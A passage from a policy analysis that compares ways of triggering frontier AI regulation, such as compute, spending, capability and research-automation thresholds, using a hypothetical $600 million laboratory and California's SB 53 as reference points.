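| Annual revenue above $500 million | No | – |
| Annual research spending above $1 billion | No | – |
| Annual research spending above $500 million | Yes | When the laboratory sets its budget |
| Capability equal to the best public models | Yes | When someone tests the model |
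| AI does most of the research | Yes | When someone measures it |
| Research is twice as fast as before | Unclear | The laboratory may have no earlier pace |

The level of the spending threshold matters as much as the choice of trigger. The $1 billion figure that Ball and Ramakrishnan offered only as an illustration would miss this laboratory, but a legislature that wanted to cover such companies could choose $500 million. California's proposed change would cover the laboratory only if $600 million counted as a significant investment and the law no longer also required a model above 10^26 operations.

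The capability trigger depends heavily on release. Outside testers would soon notice the model if the laboratory sold it, but a model kept for the laboratory's own research might not be tested by anyone else unless the law already required independent verification. The research-automation trigger has the same difficulty, because the state must have some reason to send an auditor to a company of 80 people.

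A cap on the share of compute used for research would disrupt the laboratory far more than it would a large developer with a popular chatbot. The laboratory has few customers to serve, so it might use 95% of its compute for research. To comply with a 20% limit, it would have to leave most of its chips idle or rent them out. Legislators could instead cap the absolute amount of research compute, but a cap high enough to exempt small laboratories might not restrict this laboratory either.

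Suppose another laboratory learns the method and trains an identical model on a total budget of $40 million. Only the capability trigger is likely to cover this laboratory. Lowering the spending threshold to $40 million would also bring in many ordinary start-ups, so testing the model is the only good way to cover the laboratory.

### What compute still does better

The best argument for a compute threshold is that it protects developers of smaller models. A university group planning a run of 10^22 operations can multiply three numbers and know that a threshold of 10^26 doesn't apply, without hiring a lawyer or outside tester or arguing about whether its model is dangerous. A capability trigger without a compute filter would remove that certainty. If testing cost $100,000 per model, checking the 324 models that Epoch AI thought had passed 10^23 operations by May 2025 would cost $32.4 million,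 and most of those models would turn out to be harmless.

Caputo adds that while progress depended on ever larger pretraining runs, governments could trace scarce chips and energy to a few companies and roughly predict what the next model would do.

The opposing argument is that the threshold exempts models trained with few operations, which are no longer always small or safe. The laboratory with a $600 million budget gets the same exemption as the university group. So does any Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations, although its developer can easily afford to comply. If a model can help someone attack a hospital, the people at risk are no safer because it took little compute to train. This objection is convincing against using compute as the only trigger, but it doesn't justify making the university group prove that its model is harmless.

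Legislators could keep many of the advantages of a compute trigger by counting a company's total compute use instead of a single model's training. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a version based on a company's compute spending. If the laboratory in the example spent $400 million of its budget on chip time, it could buy about 5.7 × 10^26 operations a year at Heim and Koessler's prices. Even if its experiments used the chips only a third as efficiently, the total would be 1.9 × 10^26. An annual company-wide threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore cover the laboratory, and the university group could still rule itself out with simple arithmetic.

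### Giving the law several ways to apply

A company can avoid SB 53's heavier duties by staying below either threshold. Legislators could instead cover any developer that meets at least one of several conditions. This rule would miss a developer only if every condition missed it, but it would wrongly cover a developer if even one condition did.

Adding a second test helps most when the two tests miss developers for different reasons. Suppose a training-compute test misses 40% of dangerous developers and a revenue test misses 30%. If the misses were unrelated, a law covering developers that meet either test would miss only 12%. The misses are probably related, since a new laboratory with an efficient model may fall below both thresholds. A capability test would add more than a revenue test, because it can cover a company that has little money and used little compute.

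Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a related combination. A law could apply to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or had spent at least $100 million on compute for one, and then regulate all of that developer's risky activities. They see this as a possible step towards a trigger based wholly on the company. In California, a large frontier developer would no longer owe fewer duties for a stronger model just because training it took less compute.

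The duties each condition triggers should also depend on what that condition can show. Research spending, training compute and annual company-wide compute can be known early, so any of them could trigger registration, secure computers and independent verification during training. None of them shows that a model is dangerous, so none would justify blocking a release by itself. Test results could trigger the stronger safeguards. Evidence that AI had taken over most research decisions could trigger closer monitoring and, if the legislature grants the power, a cap.

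A capable developer that met none of the early conditions would still be covered once someone tested its model. The state could let its verification organisations examine any released model that performed far better than its compute or its developer's budget would predict. These examinations would identify the $40 million laboratory if it released its model. If the laboratory used the model only internally, the state would still learn of it only through an incident, an employee or the laboratory itself.

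Each added condition also creates another definition that lawyers can dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states with similar compute tests could count operations differently, so that a model is covered in one state but not in another. States could also measure spending and automation differently. California, New York and Illinois currently define a frontier model in the same words. If California alone adopts new conditions, a developer could owe the strictest duties there and none in the other two.
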